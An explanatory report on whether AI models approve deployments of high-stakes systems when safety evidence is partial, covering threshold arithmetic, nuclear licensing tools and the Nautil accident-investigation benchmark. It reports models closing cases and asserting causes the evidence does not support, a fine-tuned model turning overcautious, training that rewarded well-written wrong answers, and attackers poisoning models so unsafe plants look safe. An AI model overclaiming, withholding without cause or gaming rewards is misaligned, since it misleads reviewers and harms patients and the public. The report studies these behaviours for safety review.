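# Whether AI models endorse deployment of high-stakes systems when safeguards are only partial

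## What does it mean for a model to endorse a deployment?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read and draft documents about the safety of other systems. An engineer can give a model a file on a medical device, reactor design, piece of software or another AI model and ask whether the system is ready for use. The model endorses the deployment if it answers yes, or yes with conditions. The stakes are high when a failure could kill people or do lasting damage. In such cases the safety evidence is often strong in some areas and thin in others, and this report covers how models answer then and whether they say yes too easily.

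A model's *deployment verdict* is its answer to whether a system should go into use. It takes one of four forms: approve, approve with conditions, withhold approval until more evidence comes in, or reject. Withholding and rejecting both keep the system out of use for now, but a reviewer who withholds objects to the evidence rather than to the system itself. Whether conditional approval allows immediate use depends on when the condition must be met. "Approve, once the system passes the missing test" amounts to withholding, while "Approve, and run the missing test within the year" lets the system go into use before the test has been run.

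A verdict can be wrong in two ways. *False approval* means approving a system that does not meet the stated standard for readiness, and *false withholding* means holding back one that does. False withholding also harms people, since patients who wait for a good device keep using a worse one.

### Safety cases, safeguards and what remains

A system's *safety dossier* is the set of documents a reviewer receives about its hazards, tests and safeguards. Some dossiers contain a *safety case*. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing on AI and nuclear safety for the AI Now Institute in November 2025, define this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use in one stated setting. A safety case for use on a hospital ward therefore does not cover use at home. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety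 cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case. It may be direct evidence that the claim is false, a flaw in the test behind the claim, or a weak inference from the test to the claim, as when engineers test an alarm in a quiet laboratory and conclude that people will hear it in a factory. Looking for defeaters is much of a reviewer's job, since the people who write a safety case are mostly trying to support it. If nobody looks for them, the safety case becomes what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only serves to justify a decision already made.

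Feakins and colleagues use the standard engineering definitions of hazard, risk and residual risk. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Engineers first try to eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they try to make the harm less likely or less severe. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. In a nuclear plant it never reaches zero, because running the plant always carries some chance of a radiological spill. Someone therefore has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and safety engineers call that person or body the risk owner.

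*Partial safeguards* are protections that cover only some of the known hazards or conditions, or that have been only partly tested. The two cases call for different responses. A partly tested safeguard may work perfectly well under the conditions nobody has checked, while the makers of an incomplete one already know of cases it does not cover.

### An invented dossier

An imaginary insulin-dosing controller reads a glucose sensor and automatically sets a diabetic patient's dose. Its developers ran it for 1,000 simulated patient-days and saw no serious dosing errors. They gave it an alarm, listed ten faults the alarm should catch, and tested it on nine of them. They have not tested it on the tenth, slow sensor drift, in which the reading gradually diverges from the patient's true glucose level. Patients can also call an emergency line, but it closes at night.

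The missing drift test is a case of incomplete evidence, and running it would show whether the alarm catches drift. The emergency line is an incomplete safeguard. Testing it won't help, because we already know that nobody answers patients' calls at night. The developers could hire night staff or restrict the controller to wards with nurses on duty around the clock. Otherwise, the risk owner has to accept the residual risk openly.

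The two gaps also make each other worse. If the sensor drifts upward, the controller reads too high a glucose level and gives too much insulin, which can cause low blood sugar. This is especially dangerous during sleep, when the patient may not notice it and the line is closed. A reviewer who judges each gap separately could find both tolerable and miss how they interact. The 1,000 clean days are evidence, though about simulated patients, and we can calculate how low an error rate they support.

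Any of the four verdicts could be right here, depending partly on the *decision threshold*, the probability of serious harm above which a reviewer withholds approval. Two reviewers can agree on every fact in the dossier and still reach different verdicts because one tolerates more risk.

### Models in nuclear licensing

Models already do work related to decisions of this kind. In *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines*, the Department of Energy (2026) announced a trial of Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar. The team had it convert a preliminary safety analysis for a generic high-temperature gas reactor, written for the department's own authorization process, into the equivalent sections of a commercial licence application. Gordian generated 208 pages in one day, a job that typically takes a team four to six weeks. It also flagged information that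 a complete application would need but the source documents lacked. An expert then checked the output for accuracy, omissions and consistency, and judged it favourably.

The trial was narrower than it appears from the headline figures. *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the document was a single chapter of an application, and that the expert found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. Gordian follows experts' step-by-step instructions to retrieve and cite passages from source documents, so gaps in the preliminary analysis carried over into the draft. Gordian also had trouble telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating range, which is a serious confusion because a plant that normally ran up to its safety limits would have no margin left. The department called the search for missing information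 comprehensive but published no count of the gaps that Gordian overlooked, so it is hard to tell whether the search was thorough or found only the obvious omissions.

Nobody asked Gordian whether the reactor was safe. Converting a document is quite different from judging whether to deploy a reactor, though finding what the document lacks is closer to that. The department also plans a reviewing agent that will compare AI-generated documents with the regulator's guidance and confirm that they are ready to submit. This would come closer still, because the agent would be judging readiness, though only of the paperwork and not yet of the plant.

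The regulator is adopting models as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US civilian reactors. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, by its chief AI officer, Flanders, lists AI uses under way or in development, including reviews of licence renewals, repeat builds of advanced reactors, and power uprates (requests to run an existing reactor at higher output). Staff also have an in-house chatbot, SimplifAI, which runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents. As of March 2026, most of the agency's AI uses were still pilots, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). By June, its chief data officer, Basia Sall, was crediting AI with shorter reviews, Graham (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*.

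Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes how the agency uses SimplifAI in uprate reviews. Each review spans about 120 technical areas, and the agency wants to finish it in under twelve months. SimplifAI helps staff check whether an application addresses the required elements and extract the relevant parts of the plant's existing licence. Reviewers are also trying it for comparing an application with precedents and with questions the agency put to earlier applicants. It also sorts the application's technical sections into three bins under the agency's "graded approach" to review. Of these tasks, sorting comes closest to a safety judgment, since the bin presumably affects how closely a human reviews the section.

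Demand for such work will probably grow. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants support a commercial licence application with analyses and test data from government demonstration reactors. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still identify every difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. In the trial, Gordian carried an analysis from one process into the other. Identifying the differences that matter is harder, and if one were omitted, the result could look exactly as if there were none.

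### The dispute over AI in licensing

Supporters first argue that AI would save time and labour. The Department of Energy describes licensing as repeated manual review and small clerical corrections that can take years, and cites a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center finding that AI could cut drafting time and review cycles by as much as half. Dave (2026), in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, estimates savings of 65% in time and up to 77% in labour. These figures are projections from people who develop or sponsor the tools.

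Supporters also argue that AI drafting could improve safety. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian finds missing or inconsistent information that several rounds of human review might not catch. If this holds up, AI drafting would prevent some false approvals. Supporters do not propose removing the experts. Nelli Babayan of Microsoft, quoted in Axios' *Microsoft, Google and others seek to flip the nuclear-AI script* (2025), described the company's licensing tool as "created for human refinement", with a person free to edit any section.

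Guerra and Khlaaf argue that licensing is meant to ensure that the people responsible for a hazard understand and control it, and that the documents record the understanding those people reached in the process. They therefore reject the premise that licensing is mainly paperwork. On their view, a generated document serves little of its purpose even if every sentence in it is true, because nobody had to do the reasoning.

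Guerra and Khlaaf also expect false statements in documents that models write, which can read as compliant but contain subtle errors, omissions or misread dose limits. People tend to trust machine output over other sources (automation bias), and a check careful enough to counteract this could take longer than writing the document unaided. Heavy reliance on the tools would weaken personal accountability, which they count as part of a plant's safety culture. They also warn that an attacker who corrupted a model or its training data could make it produce documents in which an unsafe plant appears safe.

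For safety cases, they rely on a March 2025 review by two NASA researchers, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can generate sound safety arguments or parts of them. Graydon and Lehman doubted that further training on past safety cases would help, reasoning that text resembling old arguments will not supply defeaters that depend on new knowledge of how such arguments fail.

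Some of this evidence is dated. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test of short factual questions on which GPT-4o and a Claude model scored below 50%, and a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19%. Both concern models from 2024 and early 2025, and a quiz score was never a good proxy for the quality of a safety argument. The worry about human checkers is less dated. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are harder to find because the text around them is fluent and mostly correct, and the supporters' plan depends on experts finding them. One expert's favourable assessment of one chapter is weak evidence that they will. A better test would be to plant known omissions in a set of drafts and count how many of them the experts caught.

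### Who decides

Under the NRC's stated policy, people make the decision. NRC's *How We Are Using AI* describes AI as a support tool that does not replace professional judgment or legal interpretation. In the case of the Long Mott Generating Station, four gas-cooled reactors proposed for Calhoun County, Texas, the agency's staff recommended in NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) that the Commission make the safety findings necessary for a construction permit. An advisory committee had separately reviewed the novel safety questions and reported to the Commission, which makes the final decision.

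The staff were also judging incomplete evidence, since they had only a preliminary design. They found "reasonable assurance" that the final design would conform to its design basis with adequate margin for safety. Approval on those terms is defensible because it covers only construction, and operation needs a further authorization. Roles are less clearly separated in other cases, as when an AI company releases its own model and is both developer and risk owner.

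A model in such a chain can only advise, so its verdict does harm or good by influencing the people who read it. If a chatbot wrongly describes an application as complete, a busy reviewer may not look for the missing test.

### Five routes to a false approval

Suppose the stated standard requires a test of every listed fault, and a model approves the insulin controller with one of the ten tests missing. The model may have overlooked the gap because the dossier lists the nine passed tests and doesn't mention the tenth. Or it may have noticed the gap but misjudged the evidence, reasoning that an alarm which catches nine faults will surely catch another. In both cases the model believes the dossier proves more than it does, and the result is an *overconfident approval*. The model may instead have understood the danger correctly and tolerated too much risk. Something outside the dossier may also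 have biased it towards approval, such as training that rewarded agreeable answers, or a question that offered only "approve" and "reject" and left no way to ask for the missing test. Finally, it may have deferred to someone, perhaps a user who mentioned that the launch is on Monday, or a senior engineer whose signature is already in the file. The verdict is the same in all five cases, but the remedies differ. A checklist of required tests would help a model that overlooked sensor drift, but would do little for one that saw the problem and approved the controller anyway.

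## When is it right to approve a partly safeguarded system?

Some residual risk always remains, so a gap in a safety dossier cannot by itself make approval a mistake. Engineers use "safe" for systems that still have hazards. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, calls the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, safe when its operators control the risks as its protection requirements specify. A later accident does not prove that an approval was wrong, either. In September 2008 an electrical fault in the LHC released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel, and the flow was well beyond the "maximum credible incident" of an earlier risk analysis. Whether the people who relied on that analysis made a mistake depends on what they could have known then and how much risk they had agreed to run. To call a decision mistaken, we need a standard,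 set beforehand, for how much doubt is too much.

### The decision threshold

Suppose a reviewer must approve or withhold now, with no chance of further evidence. Let p be the probability that the system is unsafe, in the sense that it fails the stated standard. Approving an unsafe system costs H, withholding a safe one costs D, and a correct verdict costs nothing. The expected cost of approving is then pH, and that of withholding is (1 − p)D. Approving is cheaper when pH is less than (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

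p < D / (D + H).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false withholding (H = 99D), the threshold is 1%. A well-calibrated reviewer is right 95% of the time when she says she is 95% sure. If she is 95% sure that the system is safe, approving it has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99D, or 4.95D, against 0.95D for withholding. She should withhold approval, even though she thinks the system is very probably safe. With H = 9D the threshold rises to 10%, and she should approve the system on the same evidence, because the right decision depends on how bad each error is as well as on her confidence.

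Other fields use the same rule. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) derives it for approving manufacturing capabilities. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to adversarial tests of AI models and states that a developer should deploy only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most D to H. In medicine, it goes back to Pauker and Kassirer, whose model gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

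The formula is easy to misuse, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) warns against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the harm. For a deployment, if p is the probability that the system has a dangerous flaw, H should be the average harm a flawed system would do, allowing for the chance that it harms nobody. If p is already the probability of a death, H must be the full harm of that death. A reviewer who discounts H again for the chance that nobody dies sets the threshold too high and approves too readily. Djulbegovic and colleagues also found it unclear how widely used risk cut-offs for recurrent blood clots were calculated. A language model acting as reviewer also applies some threshold, even if nobody has given it one.

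D also depends on how long approval is withheld. If the insulin controller's missing drift test takes three weeks, patients lose only three weeks of benefit by waiting for it. If D in the first example were a tenth as large, the threshold would fall from 1% to about 0.1%. A missing test is therefore a strong reason to wait when it is quick and likely to settle the matter, but a weaker one when it would take ten years.

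### What a clean test record proves

The controller's developers saw no serious dosing errors in 1,000 simulated patient-days. If the days are independent and the true error rate is r per day, the probability of seeing no errors is (1 − r)^1,000, which equals 5% when r is about 0.3%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so 0.3% is the upper 95% confidence bound. At that rate, 10,000 patients would experience 30 serious errors a day. For n trials without an error, the bound is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a given complication.

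Thirty a day is the highest plausible rate given the test result, and the true rate may be far lower. It would also be wrong to approve the system because 0.3% is below a decision threshold of 1%. The 0.3% is a rate of errors per day, while the 1% is a probability that the system fails its standard. Suppose the standard allows one serious error per 10,000 patient-days. A controller at that limit would pass the 1,000-day test about 90% of the time, and one with twice the permitted rate would pass about 82% of the time. Because a clean run barely distinguishes the two, a reviewer who wants to be more than 99% sure that the controller meets the standard must rely mostly on other evidence, such as component tests or the record of similar devices.

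Still, the clean run all but rules out frequent errors, because a controller that made a serious error on 1% of days would have had about one chance in 23,000 of a clean record. Kaur makes the same point about AI safety tests, which critics sometimes dismiss altogether. A developer might want to tell a model that does harm in 1% of trials from one that does harm half as often. If the developer starts with even odds between the two and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay, this takes 915 clean trials. At a harm rate of one in 10,000, the number rises to 92,097, but the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items.

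The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 days came from 100 simulated patients followed for ten days each, a patient whose first day went well would probably have had a good second day too. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With clusters of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 days are equivalent to about 526 independent days. The bound roughly doubles, to 57 errors a day among 10,000 patients. The adjustment is rough, but it moves the bound in the right direction.

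More simulation cannot help with a fault that the simulator leaves out. If no simulated sensor ever drifts, we would learn nothing about drift from a million clean days. Kaur argues more generally that a test bounds the rate of harm only under the conditions from which the testers drew their cases, and that applying the bound to real use requires a separate assumption that real conditions are like those in the test. Similarly, when a drug trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

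### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often respond to a gap in one safeguard by pointing to the others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this response depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail together once in ten billion times. If they always fail on the same occasions, all ten will fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

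Real systems fall between these extremes. Engineers describe their position with the *beta factor*, the share of a component's failures whose cause disables the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) puts it at about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when the components share their environment, design or maintenance. Even a small beta factor matters. If two alarms each miss 1% of dangerous readings and fail independently, they both miss one in 10,000. With a beta factor of 5%, they both miss about six in 10,000, five of them because of the shared cause.

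At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, a single tsunami bypassed several layers of protection and flooded the diesel generators that supplied emergency power, along with some of the backup batteries, according to the IAEA's *Learning from Fukushima Daiichi*. The insulin controller may have the same weakness on a small scale. If its alarm uses the same sensor that sets the dose, a drifting sensor makes both unreliable, and a reviewer would be wrong to count the alarm as an independent second layer.

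The evidence is thinner for AI models. In a theoretical analysis, Dung and Mai examined seven AI safety techniques for seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failures.

Adding reviewers runs into the same difficulty. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine language models used as judges, from seven model families, were worth roughly two independent votes. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals and took a majority vote. On chemicals with several statements, the weakest model failed in 30 of 70 runs, the vote failed in one, and the best model alone failed in none. The test covered only nine chemicals, and reading hazard statements is very different from judging a reactor.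 The vote protected against a bad reviewer, but someone who already knew which model was best had little to gain from it.

### Pilots and conditional approval

A pilot gives the reviewer a third choice. It limits the harm a false approval can do and produces evidence that the reviewer lacks. If 100 patients use the insulin controller on a ward where nurses are present all night to notice errors, an error rate of 0.3% a day means about two serious errors a week. After ten days, the developers have 1,000 real patient-days to compare with the simulated ones.

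A small trial works when the harm grows with the number of people exposed, and when staff can spot a failure and stop the trial in time. The trial must also resemble the later use. A trial on a ward full of nurses is a poor guide to how the system will perform for a patient asleep at home. A small trial can also miss rare faults. A hundred sensors might run for months before one drifts, so the developers should still run the drift test first. Where a single failure could be catastrophic, as in a reactor, keeping the trial small does not make H small. A developer also cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights, the numbers that define it, because other people will have copies.

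AI companies can also limit who has access to a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from cyberattacks under different kinds of access to the most advanced models. By its estimates for June 2026, only use inside the company was clearly within the proposed limit for acceptable harm, and public access exceeded it. Access for trusted customers could qualify if independent audits showed that the safeguards worked well enough. The estimates rest more on assumed scenarios than on measured attacks, so the ranking of the access options is more reliable than the numbers.

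A condition protects people only if someone must act when it isn't met. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 10% on this point because it provided for a review before external deployment but did not clearly commit the developer to halting development if safeguards fell short. For the insulin controller, a usable condition would specify the wards, the date by which the developers must finish the drift test, and the number of serious errors that ends the pilot, all of which "Approve with continued monitoring" leaves out.

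### Scores and hard blocks

If a reviewer scores each kind of evidence and takes the average, evidence about one hazard makes up for missing evidence about another. For example, 1,000 clean days would raise the average even if there were no evidence about sensor drift, on which those days have no bearing. Some release procedures therefore include a *hard block*, a rule that stops a release whatever the other scores are.

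*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a marketing assistant built on language models. Over 38 test runs, each version had to meet separate standards for completed tasks, retained context, speed, safety and cited evidence. The first two runs scored 100% on tasks and 97% on safety but cited sources in only half the cases that required them. Their four percentage scores averaged about 87%. The procedure rejected both versions, but would have passed them without the evidence standard. Maiorano classes them as severe failures based on the procedure's own criteria, so the study does not independently show that either version would have harmed anyone.

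*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) makes a fuller proposal for AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions for a user. Its index scores an agent from 0 to 100 on its tested behaviour, the instructions and information it works with, its compliance with regulations, and the organisation's control over it. The index combines the four scores with a geometric mean, so a low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. But an agent with three scores of 95 and one of 25 still gets 68, above the minimum of 65 for "ready with caveats".

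Hard blocks are meant to close that loophole by capping the total at 64. The conditions that trigger one are:

- a prohibited use
- a critical safety failure
- a score for resisting hallucination (making things up) below a set floor
- a breach of the rules on using tools
- a critical technical finding
- missing evidence of mandatory compliance
- an unresolved finding about governance
- too little capability for the level of risk

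If a whole dimension lacks sufficient evidence, the index marks the agent as incomplete and blocks its release until someone supplies it.

Bousetouane, whose company makes the software, tested the index on twelve agents in healthcare and finance. Each agent received a score from one set of adversarial exchanges and passed or failed on a different set. Eight failed. The index ranked the agents well, with a randomly chosen failing agent scoring below a randomly chosen passing one 98% of the time. The reported figures were 94% for a plain average and 97% for the index without hard blocks. But the hard blocks cannot have produced the increase from 97% to 98%. All six blocked agents had already scored below 57, so the cap changed no score, and the published scores give 98% with or without it. More worryingly, two of the three agents rated "ready with caveats" failed. Both ran on the weakest model,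 and the rule about insufficient capability did not stop them.

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with missing evidence. The AGO system decides whether a company should release a new version of a tool that answers questions from its documents. It can promote the version, send it to a person for review, block it, or declare it "not evaluable". Under its "no implicit pass" principle, missing evidence can lead to review or to "not evaluable" but never to promotion. If a model used as a judge returns a malformed score, AGO records a failure instead of guessing a number. Certain findings, such as leaked personal data or a failure to match the expected source, always block the version, even if someone has mistakenly set that check to "observe only".

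The principle works only if AGO records a missing check as a failure. Its formula returns "not evaluable" only when a test case has no results at all, so if nine checks pass and nobody records the tenth, the formula promotes the case. AGO can record the missing sensor drift check for the insulin controller because sensor drift is on the developers' list of ten faults, but it could not do this for an eleventh fault that nobody had listed.

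Zeloni and colleagues did not test this rule separately. They simulated AGO's statistical comparison of old and new versions, using complete data. When the new version was truly worse by five percentage points, AGO promoted it in 22% to 35% of runs, depending on the number of test cases. A naive rule based only on the observed pass rates promoted it in 29% to 42%. AGO also produced more false alarms. When nothing had changed, it held back 24% to 49% of versions, compared with 18% to 44% for the naive rule. AGO's advantage in catching worse versions came from a stricter threshold, which someone had to choose. With a more permissive setting and the same data, AGO promoted 30% to 44% of the worse versions, no clear improvement over the naive rule.

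Hard blocks can also be too rigid. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes intensive care units where the written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives an infusion. In an emergency, the nurse may give the infusion on the doctor's instruction, and the doctor writes the prescription later. Software that always enforced the written rule could delay a drug the patient needs immediately. A hard block is easiest to defend when it covers a hazard that no other evidence addresses and the people it stops can supply what is missing.

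### Who bears the residual risk

The threshold formula adds up harm and expense regardless of who bears them. Suppose the insulin controller meets the threshold, but nearly all the remaining danger falls on patients who live alone, while the hospital saves money by closing the emergency line at night. The total would be the same if the hospital bore the danger itself.

Habli and colleagues put this question at the top of their safety case. Their "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) argument draws on four principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. The developer must argue that the benefits, the tolerable residual risk and any limits on autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. Under two of the supporting claims, no group may bear risk without receiving any benefit, and the deployment must not entrench existing inequalities.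 The developer must also justify the trade-offs openly, so that those affected, or a regulator on their behalf, can challenge them.

Consent changes what a reviewer may accept. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a patient's own values to the medical threshold by weighting the harms of treatment against those of the disease. A patient who minds the side effects twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before treatment makes sense. Patients can weigh the controller's gaps this way only if someone tells them about the night closure and the missing drift test. Consent also means more when people can withdraw it. A patient can stop using a controller, but people who live near a reactor cannot switch it off, and someone harmed by a cyberattack that a public model made easier may never have used the model. A public body has to decide for people in such cases, and irreversible harm calls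 for a lower threshold because nobody can correct the mistake.

Even a fair and freely accepted risk may be larger than it needs to be. Under the BIG argument, efforts to reduce risk should be proportionate. If the hospital could staff the line at night for a modest sum, it should do so before asking patients to accept the danger, but it need not spend without limit on a hazard that is already remote. Habli and colleagues add that safety measures should not reduce fairness or autonomy without justification.

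### The case against excessive caution

A reviewer who withheld approval over every gap would approve nothing, and would have to withdraw approval from most systems now in use. Guarding against one danger can also create another, as Habli and colleagues show with a satellite that detects wildfires. A missed fire endangers people, but so can a false alarm, by sending crews away from a real fire. The safety requirement therefore limits false alarms to the number raised by the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

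A reviewer can also count caution twice, because H already includes the extra weight on a false approval, and replacing the expected error rate with the worst plausible one adds it again. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper 95% bounds chosen to be conservative may backfire when used in a later decision. Suppose manual dosing now causes 20 serious errors a day among the 10,000 patients. The controller's upper bound is 30 a day, so a reviewer who treats the bound as a forecast will withhold the controller. Yet even a reviewer who began by considering every daily error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, a very pessimistic view of a medical device, should expect only about ten errors a day after 1,000 clean simulated days. If those days are a fair guide to real ones, withholding the controller would result in about ten more serious errors a day than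 approving it.

The simulation left out sensor drift, so neither figure includes it. The argument against delay is also weakest for sensor drift, because three weeks of testing would harm patients far less than never giving them the device.

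## Can models tell when safety evidence is sufficient?

A direct test would involve giving models many safety dossiers that differ only in how complete the safeguards are, asking whether they would approve deployment in each case, and counting the approvals. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from tasks that share part of the problem, such as deciding whether an accident file establishes a cause or criticising a written safety argument.

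### Closing an accident investigation

The closest test of this question comes from accident investigation. An investigator must decide whether the evidence gathered so far is enough to state a cause, and many official reports conclude that it isn't. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) turns such reports into Nautil, a test for language models. Of its 731 cases, 140 come from transport and chemical-safety boards, 142 from US aviation investigations, 130 from US vehicle-defect investigations, and 319 from server anomalies at a large internet company.

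The model starts with a brief, a few items of evidence, and an index that lists the rest under neutral titles. The median case has 115 items and the largest has 682. In each turn, the model writes a note on its current hypotheses and can request up to twelve more items. Within 15 turns, it must either close the case, stating a cause and citing evidence, or leave it open and name what is missing. For cases built from official reports, the right answer is to close the case if the investigators determined the cause and otherwise to leave it open.

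Closing a case resembles approval, and leaving it open resembles withholding approval until more evidence comes in. The main results cover 64 test cases from official reports, 23 with a determined cause and 41 without. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the cases and closed all 23 it should have closed. It also closed 17 of the 41 undetermined cases, so 17 of its 40 closures were premature. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left 35 of the 41 undetermined cases open, but also left open five of the 23 it should have closed.

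If H is the harm from a false closure and D the harm from a false withholding, as in the threshold formula, Gemini's mistakes add up to 17H and GPT-6 Sol's to 6H + 5D. GPT-6 Sol's mistakes therefore do less harm whenever H is more than about half of D, which is true in any high-stakes case. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-6 Sol, because most cases were included only if GPT-6 Sol, shown the official finding, could write an investigation that passed an audit. Each model also had only one attempt per case.

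In one case, a small aircraft twice failed to climb, and on the third takeoff it reached about 20 feet and hit trees. A test after the accident found one weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini wrote that the reason for the weak cylinder "could not be determined" but still closed the case. Someone who read only the verdict would not have learned about this gap.

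Bi and colleagues also counted how often answers presented as established something the evidence only suggested. GPT-6 Sol judged that 91% of Gemini's answers overstated the evidence in this way, while Claude Sonnet 5 put the figure at 55% for the same answers. The 91% therefore partly reflects GPT-6 Sol's strictness as a judge, as well as Gemini's carelessness. The 17 premature closures are firmer evidence because a program can count them without a judge.

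### Recognising the source

A model can score well on such a test without weighing the evidence. The boards determined a cause in 110 of their 140 cases, while the aviation investigators did so in 19 of 142 and the vehicle-defect investigators in seven of 130. Bi and colleagues therefore tried a rule that closes every board case and leaves all the others open, without using any evidence. They scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on cases that should close and cases that should stay open. The rule scored 83.0, above GPT-6 Sol (81.8) and Gemini (79.3).

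To remove this shortcut, they calculated balanced accuracy separately within each source and averaged the results. The rule then scores exactly 50, because it gives the same answer for every case from a given source. Gemini scored 77.0 and GPT-6 Sol 73.0, so both were using some information in the files themselves. It is uncertain how much, because only five of the aviation and vehicle test cases had a determined cause. On the board cases alone, Gemini scored 70.0 and GPT-6 Sol 71.7.

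A model could take a similar shortcut when reviewing deployments. If dossiers from experienced manufacturers usually deserve approval, the model could build up a good record by recognising the manufacturer, and we would learn little from that record about how it would handle a bad dossier from an experienced manufacturer.

### Removing the grounds for a conclusion

A second test holds the source fixed. For each case that should close, Bi and colleagues removed every item on which the conclusion rested. They also made a control version by removing the same number of other items. A model that follows the evidence should close the control and leave the first version open, while a model that responds only to the amount of evidence should treat the two alike.

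On the 23 report-based cases, Gemini closed 100% of the controls and 93% of the versions with the grounds for closing removed. GPT-6 Sol closed 19 controls and eight of the versions without grounds. The test favours GPT-6 Sol, because the "grounds" were the items it had cited when it wrote the model answers. Some files might also have contained other evidence that justified closing. But in ten of the cases, no removed item seemed to be restated elsewhere in the file. In those cases, Gemini still closed 93% of the versions without grounds, while GPT-6 Sol closed 90% of the controls and 40% of the versions without grounds.

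This result is the most relevant to deployment verdicts because one version of each case includes the decisive evidence and the other lacks it. If Gemini treated safety dossiers the same way, it would approve the insulin controller about as readily without the key tests as with them. GPT-6 Sol's result shows that not all current models fail this way, but it still closed eight of 23 cases without the grounds for doing so, which would be a poor record for a safety reviewer.

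Models could do better or worse at safety review than at accident investigation. An investigator can establish the cause of an accident with one well-supported chain of evidence. A safety reviewer has to be satisfied about every important hazard, including those that have not yet hurt anyone, and so has more chances to miss a gap. On the other hand, a deployment standard may list the required tests, which the reviewer can check the dossier against. Nautil also attaches no harm to closing a case too early, so it cannot show whether a model would be more careful if a mistake could kill a patient.

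The length of a file may also matter. A small model that Bi and colleagues trained for the task read about two thirds of the items in files with up to 50. In files with more than about 100 items, the number it read levelled off at 30 to 40. Real dossiers can be far longer, and a reviewer that reads only part of one cannot confirm that a test is missing from the rest.

### Training a model to leave cases open

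Bi and colleagues fine-tuned the small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 545 example investigations, most of them written by GPT-6 Sol. The share of undetermined cases it left open rose from 19% to 94%. The share of its answers containing overstatement fell from 97% to 35%, or from 81% to 11% by the more lenient judge's count. The training made the model more restrained but hardly better at diagnosis, since it named the right cause 56% of the time, compared with 54% before.

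The model learned restraint from examples in its training data. When that data left out every investigation that ended with an open case, the model trained on it never left a test case open. Prompting had much less effect. Instructing the untrained model to keep a ledger of its hypotheses raised its balanced accuracy from 49.9 to 55.3, but it still overstated in 95% of its answers.

Fine-tuning also produced false withholding. The trained model closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed, down from 81%. Developers need to know which test is missing before they can fix the problem, but the model named specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open, whereas Gemini did so in all of them.

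Bi and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. The version that worked gave +1 for a correct decision to close a case or leave it open and −1 for a wrong one, with small penalties for faults such as citing unread evidence. The model closed 81% of the cases it should have closed and left 85% of the others open. In another version, a language model also scored the quality of each conclusion, and that score counted even when the decision was wrong. After ten steps of training, the model closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed. This probably happened because training compares several attempts at the same case. When all of them reached the wrong decision, their quality scores still differed, so training strengthened the best-written wrong answer.

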